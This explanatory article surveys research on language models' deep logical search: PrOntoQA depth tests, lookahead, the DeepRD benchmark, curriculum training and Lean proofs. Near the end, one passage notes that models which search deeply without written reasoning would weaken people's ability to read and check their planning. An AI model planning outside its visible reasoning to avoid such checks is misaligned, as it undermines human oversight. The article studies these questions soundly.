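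These problems grow much faster than their depth because a rule can have several conditions, each of which may need its own proof. A typical problem has 95 rules and 268 facts at depth 10, and about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts at depth 22. Proving a statement at depth 22 therefore takes thousands of steps, compared with five hops for the longest proofs in the original PrOntoQA.

To separate the effects of proof depth and text length, the researchers asked four open models questions of different depths about the same sets of facts and rules, each about 2,600 tokens long. Average accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0, where the model only has to find a fact, to 68.3% at depth 10. The same models had scored 99.1% at depth 0 with much shorter texts, so both longer texts and deeper proofs made the task harder.

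Several models answered "unprovable" more often as the problems grew. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements, claiming that support was missing when it was present. Even correct answers could rest on bad reasoning. GPT-5.5 gave 84 correct "unprovable" verdicts at that depth, but only 34 of them identified the missing fact. The tests capped most models' output at 64,000 tokens, and a higher limit might have raised some scores.

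### When matching examples are not the best

In some of the compositional tests, PaLM, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 did better with simple, single-rule examples than with examples as complex as the test question. In another experiment, the researchers removed the distractors from the examples but kept them in the test questions. They expected models to learn a shortcut from the clean examples and then fail, but accuracy hardly changed for most rules and models.

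GPT-3.5 was an exception on modus ponens and proof by cases. Asked to prove that Sally is dull, it wrote 13 sentences when five would have been enough, most of them copied from the context. Every sentence was either given in the context or followed from it. The proof appears to have failed only because "Sally is a grimpus" did not come directly after one of its premises. Some of the measured drop may therefore reflect poorly organized proofs more than invalid reasoning.

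Saparov and colleagues think these results count against a theory of in-context learning, which holds that a model processes the examples in its prompt by doing something like gradient descent. Gradient descent is the standard training method, and it adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its errors on the training data. Training usually works best on data that resemble the test, so a model that learned this way should do best when the examples in its prompt resemble the test question, but the models sometimes did better with examples that differed from it.

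The evidence is suggestive, but it does not rule the theory out. With only eight examples, ordinary training might also benefit more from short, clear cases than from long, complicated ones. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers conclude more cautiously that gradient descent is not the only mechanism at work, which fits their results better. They advise showing a model many different rules in simple examples, and including distractors when demonstrating less familiar rules, such as proof by cases.

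## Whether language models can learn to search ahead

The 2022 and 2023 studies tested already trained models whose training data the researchers could not inspect. When GPT-3 chose a wrong step in a proof, the cause could have been a lack of suitable training examples, too few parameters, or a limit of the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all language models. To distinguish these causes, Saparov, He He and others began training their own models only on search problems.

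### Proofs as paths

A proof that uses only modus ponens is a path through a directed graph, which is a network of nodes connected by arrows. Each statement, such as "Alice is a mammal", is a node, and each rule, such as "If Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur", is an arrow from one node to another. Each use of modus ponens follows one arrow, so proving a goal means finding a path to it from the starting fact. A simple program can find such paths quickly.

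Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, give a small example. Alice is a mammal, and the task is to prove that she can shiver. Two routes lead away from "mammal":

- mammal → warm-blooded → can shiver
- mammal → has fur → sheds

Both first steps are valid, but looking one step ahead finds only "warm-blooded" and "has fur", neither of which is the goal. The goal, "can shiver", is two steps ahead on the first route, so the right first step is "Alice is warm-blooded" and the problem has a lookahead of 2.

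Lookahead is the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to tell which next step is right. The first round visits every node one arrow from the start, the second visits every node two arrows away, and so on. The count stops when the search reaches the goal, or earlier if only one first step could still lead there. A long chain without branches therefore has a lookahead of 1. If the only rule about mammals were that they are warm-blooded, one round would be enough to identify the right step, even if the goal were a thousand steps away.

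By this measure, the original PrOntoQA questions are very shallow. Their lookahead is at most 2, because a property stated too early allows no further steps and the goal is one step from the right concept.

A language model can search within a forward pass or in its chain of thought. A forward pass is a single run through the model's fixed stack of layers that produces one token, and the model may compare several routes during that pass before choosing the token. In its chain of thought, the model can write out one route and go back if it fails, continuing for as long as there is room for more text. Good lookahead within each pass still helps written search, because the model takes fewer wrong turns.

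### Small transformers trained only to search

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues trained small transformers on a single task. The model received a shuffled list of a graph's directed edges, a start node and a goal node, and had to name the next node on the path to the goal. The main models had six layers and trained on 883 million generated examples, with up to 41 nodes in each graph. Because the supply of examples was almost unlimited, a shortage of data could no longer explain failure.

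The models' performance depended heavily on the kind of graph used in training. In ordinary random graphs, the lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and a model trained on these did badly at a lookahead of 5, even though its training data included some such cases. The team therefore designed a "balanced" set in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common. They also added nodes and arrows to block shortcuts, because otherwise, for example, the start would always have been the only node with no arrow pointing to it. A model trained on the balanced set was nearly perfect on every kind of graph tested. One trained only on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing larger.

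To find out how the trained models searched, the researchers altered the attention between pairs of tokens, which carries information through the network, and measured the effects. The results fit a method they call path merging. For each node, the model keeps a set of the nodes reachable from it, and each layer combines overlapping sets. If one layer represents that node 1 leads to node 3 and node 3 to node 5, the next can combine these to represent that node 1 leads to node 5. The distance covered can double at each layer, so six layers could in theory search 64 steps ahead. The trained models often combined smaller sets than they could have, because their training problems never required more, which explains why the model trained on searches of up to 12 steps stopped at 14.

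The researchers trained an eight-layer model from 14 random starting points at each graph size, and the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models did not consistently need less training than smaller ones.

Training models to write out the search did not solve the problem either. In 2022, Saparov and He had only shown GPT-3 examples of depth-first search in its prompt. Now the team trained models to continue such a search. In a separate experiment, they trained models to alternate between choosing a visited node and choosing an unexplored neighbour. Three or four layers were enough for these tasks, but the models still struggled with larger graphs, and adding parameters did not really help.

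The researchers concluded that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training, which is a lot to infer from such tiny models. They allowed that much larger models might acquire the ability, and that curriculum learning, which starts with easy examples and gradually makes them harder, might help.

### Reasoning models on deeper problems

Large reasoning models had by then done very well on existing graph tests. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek's R1 96% on the hard questions of the NLGraph benchmark. But the average lookahead of those questions is no more than about 1.8, so the scores are weak evidence that the models can search deeply.

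The team, which included Saparov, built the Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD) to test it. DeepRD has 2,220 examples, with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches at the start, plus a set of unbranched chains. Each graph comes in two forms. In one, the input is a list of numbered arrows and the model must output the whole path. In the other, the arrows become sentences about invented properties, such as "If someone is cetgu, they are imuack", and the model must output only the next step of the proof.

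With numbered arrows, the reasoning models R1 and o3-mini stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which were not trained to reason at length. The accuracy of all four eventually collapsed, at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200 for the reasoning models. On proof planning, the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at much smaller lookaheads, roughly 16 to 32. It then fell towards the 1/*B* expected from guessing among *B* branches, hovering around a half with two branches and a quarter with four.

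The researchers could afford to run the full o3 model only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where its proof-planning accuracy was close to chance. On numbered arrows, it scored 10% with two branches and zero with more. Individual scores are rough because each combination of lookahead and branches has only ten examples, but accuracy collapsed in every model.

After an earlier study, *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that reasoning models failed on large puzzles, a critic objected that token limits had cut their answers short. Rameshkumar and colleagues checked why each response in their own tests had ended and found that R1 and o3-mini rarely reached the limit. The models also tended to write less as the lookahead grew. Token limits therefore don't explain the collapse, although the models may have stopped too early.

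The researchers also read R1's reasoning on 20 large graphs where it had wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked an arrow that was in the list. In one case it considered the arrow from 860 to 227 and then wrote that the list did not contain it. After such a mistake, R1 usually reasoned correctly along the remaining branches and found no path. In 16 of another 20 cases where R1 gave an incorrect path, it had used an arrow that was not in the list.

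GPT-3's mistake with Alex in 2022 was different, because it chose another valid step instead of the right one. R1 often looked for the right step but failed to find it in a long, shuffled list. The models' failures on long unbranched chains, which require no choices, suggest the same difficulty. When the researchers listed the arrows in the order of the path, every model was nearly perfect. At large lookaheads, DeepRD may therefore measure accurate reading and record-keeping as much as planning.

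### How deep are real proofs?

Rameshkumar and colleagues compared these limits with real-world data. In a large knowledge graph, a lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile, so reasoning models should handle nearly all such path questions. Mathematical proofs looked harder, because half of those in the NaturalProofs collection have more than about 16 lines and a quarter have more than about 32, the range in which proof planning collapsed on DeepRD.

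This comparison uses the number of lines in a proof to approximate lookahead. The researchers argue that mathematics allows endless valid deductions at most points, so a wrong branch never ends and the search has to go all the way to the goal. But one can usually tell from a theorem's subject matter which deductions are worth trying, while made-up words like "cetgu" and "imuack" offer no such clues, so a 32-line proof may need much less search than a DeepRD problem with a lookahead of 32.

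In a more direct test, models looked for an error that the team had inserted into a real proof. Accuracy again dropped sharply as proofs got longer. Some of that drop may come from noisy data, since the models also reported errors in proofs the team had not altered.

### Newer models

Newer models can depend heavily on written reasoning. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 15% of a set of mazes with reasoning turned off, 92% with low reasoning effort and 96% with medium effort. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models solved only 2% to 6% with or without reasoning, but the mazes were images, so the models may have had trouble reading them.

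*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports a similar gap on chains of simple deductions. R1's error rate stayed below 1%. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning did well when the answer was stated directly but badly when it had to connect several statements. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that a reasoning model produced nearly optimal plans for Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about restacking blocks. The model did almost as well on a version disguised as an abstract graph problem.

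These are different tasks from DeepRD, so they don't show where the newest models would fail on it. Other tests suggest that limits remain. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 up to depth 12, but its performance fell sharply between depths 14 and 16.

### Training that starts with easy problems

Two studies from 2026 tested how far models can learn to search within a single forward pass, with no written reasoning. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained each model on star-shaped graph problems of one fixed depth, so it could not start with easier ones. In these graphs, several branches of equal length lead away from the start.

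A small transformer learned to search three steps ahead, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off and a few examples in its prompt, reached seven. These are the greatest depths at which the models did detectably better than chance, though not necessarily reliably. Models trained on five-step problems could handle up to eight steps, but models trained directly on eight-step problems never did better than chance. The main difficulty was therefore discovering the search method in the first place.

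Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the search, and 20 training updates were enough for the models to solve problems 20 steps deep. The problems used star graphs, which make written search easy because a model working backwards from the goal never has to choose between paths. This explains the apparent contradiction with the 2024 result.

Huang and colleagues, a group at Purdue that includes Saparov, trained their models on easy problems first, then on harder ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, to give the next step of DeepRD-style proofs without chain of thought. The first stage had lookaheads up to 8, the next up to 16, and so on. The model moved up a stage once it got 98% of recent examples right. The pool of invented property names also grew with each stage.

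With this curriculum, the model reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads up to 256. When trained on the full range from the start with the same amount of computing, the same model levelled off at about 45%. For lookaheads up to 128, both methods eventually reached 98%, but the curriculum needed less computing. The steps also had to be small, because training stalled at 128 when each stage added 64 to the maximum lookahead.

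These results qualify the 2024 finding that scale does not help. Huang and colleagues trained several sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text, and the larger ones got further with the same amount of compute once that amount was large enough. Pretraining on ordinary text, which the 2024 models did not have, also made a large difference. With equal compute, the pretrained Qwen3-0.6B reached a lookahead of 244, while a copy that started from random weights reached 35.

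However, the two studies' numbers are not directly comparable. Huang and colleagues' deepest problems consist of two chains that separate at the start, which is much simpler than the balanced graphs used in 2024.

Progress slowed as training continued. To estimate where it would end, the researchers fitted a curve that relates the lookahead reached, *L*, to the computing used, *C*:

$$L = L_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-(C/C_0)^k}\right)$$

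Here *L*<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling that the curve approaches, while *C*<sub>0</sub> and *k* set how quickly it gets there.

| Model | Lookahead reached | Fitted ceiling | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 46 | 51 | 49–57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75 | 82 | 78–83 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 133 | 235 | 175–315 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 244 | 324 | 304–404 |

The ceilings are extrapolations, and some are better supported than others. Pythia-1.4B had nearly stopped improving, and its last five steps of lookahead took 42% of the total compute. Pythia-2.8B had covered only 57% of the distance to its estimated ceiling, and a curve with a ceiling was no better than one without at predicting how long its later stages would take. Qwen3-0.6B has a much higher fitted ceiling than Pythia-1.4B despite being smaller, so size is only one factor. These figures apply to one training method, and a better method might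 raise the ceilings.

The researchers then tested whether the skill carried over to their 64-hop version of PrOntoQA. The larger Qwen3-1.7B answered 4,000 questions without a chain of thought. It scored 57.1% after curriculum training up to a lookahead of 48, 52.0% after training without the curriculum, and 53.1% in its original form. The gain over training without the curriculum is statistically significant, but all three scores are close to guessing. The test is also a poor match for the skill, because longer PrOntoQA proofs still have a lookahead of at most 2 and instead require the model to follow a long chain in a single pass.

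On ProofWriter questions that allow "Unknown" as an answer, the model trained with the curriculum scored 14.3 percentage points higher than the one trained without it. The curriculum model scored higher on 11 of 14 reasoning benchmarks. But a model trained only on ordinary instructions, with no search problems, beat the curriculum model on six of the 14.

Xu and colleagues see a possible safety benefit in the limits they found. If models have to write down any deep planning, people can read it and check it for problems. The curriculum result makes this benefit less certain, because suitable training can greatly extend the search a model does without writing anything.

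### Are the limits fundamental?

In a November 2025 talk at Purdue, *Can/Will LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Saparov (2025) asked whether language models' reasoning limits are fundamental, or whether larger models, more data or better training will remove them. He said the answer would help people understand the risks of future models.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored six months later, supports the case for better training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, which could write out its reasoning. Each question offered four conclusions, only one of which followed from the given facts. The researchers broke the proof of each of the other three by removing or reversing a single premise, so the model had to search for a proof of each conclusion.

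The amount of training needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the proof depth. For problems with only "if–then" rules, doubling the depth roughly doubled the training needed. For problems that also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all", doubling the depth multiplied it by about six. Both rates are far slower than exponential growth, in which each extra step would multiply the training needed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the failures on long problems are "not fundamental to the underlying architecture".

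However, even the models they trained on the deepest problems did no better than guessing at about three times the training depth. The researchers also tested six leading models on the same kind of problem, and all of them got substantially worse at large depths. Training can extend how far a model searches, but none of these studies produced a model that learned to search regardless of depth.

### Research proofs in 2026

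AI systems have proved new mathematical theorems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an internal version of its Astra model had found. According to Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, OpenAI had chosen problems whose main question had gone without progress for at least a decade. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that each solution came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

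In August, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem had already been proved, but translating the proof into Lean was a huge task. The agents worked in parallel for eleven days and checked one another's statements. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

Several things could explain why models can do this and still make mistakes on problems that use invented words. The studies above don't test which of them matter most.

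The meaning of a problem may guide the search for a proof. Someone working on a real theorem can draw on similar problems, known techniques and a sense of which steps look promising. DeepRD deliberately removes all such clues, so the model has to follow branches blindly. Even a very long research proof may seldom require that.

Checking may also make mistakes easier to recover from. The DeepRD models got one attempt, which a single overlooked arrow could ruin. Agents working with Lean find out when a step fails and can try again. Several agents can also explore different routes at once, and they can divide a long proof into lemmas so that no single chain of thought has to contain the whole search.

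Selection could also explain part of the difference, because a research announcement can leave out failures that a benchmark would count. Willison points out that OpenAI did not report how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. A system that solves one open problem in fifty would score 2% on a benchmark of those problems, but it would still be very useful to mathematicians.

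Finally, the models have improved. DeepRD tested models released in 2024 and 2025, and Astra is much newer. This improvement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because even GPT-5.5 became less accurate on the deepest Prolog problems.
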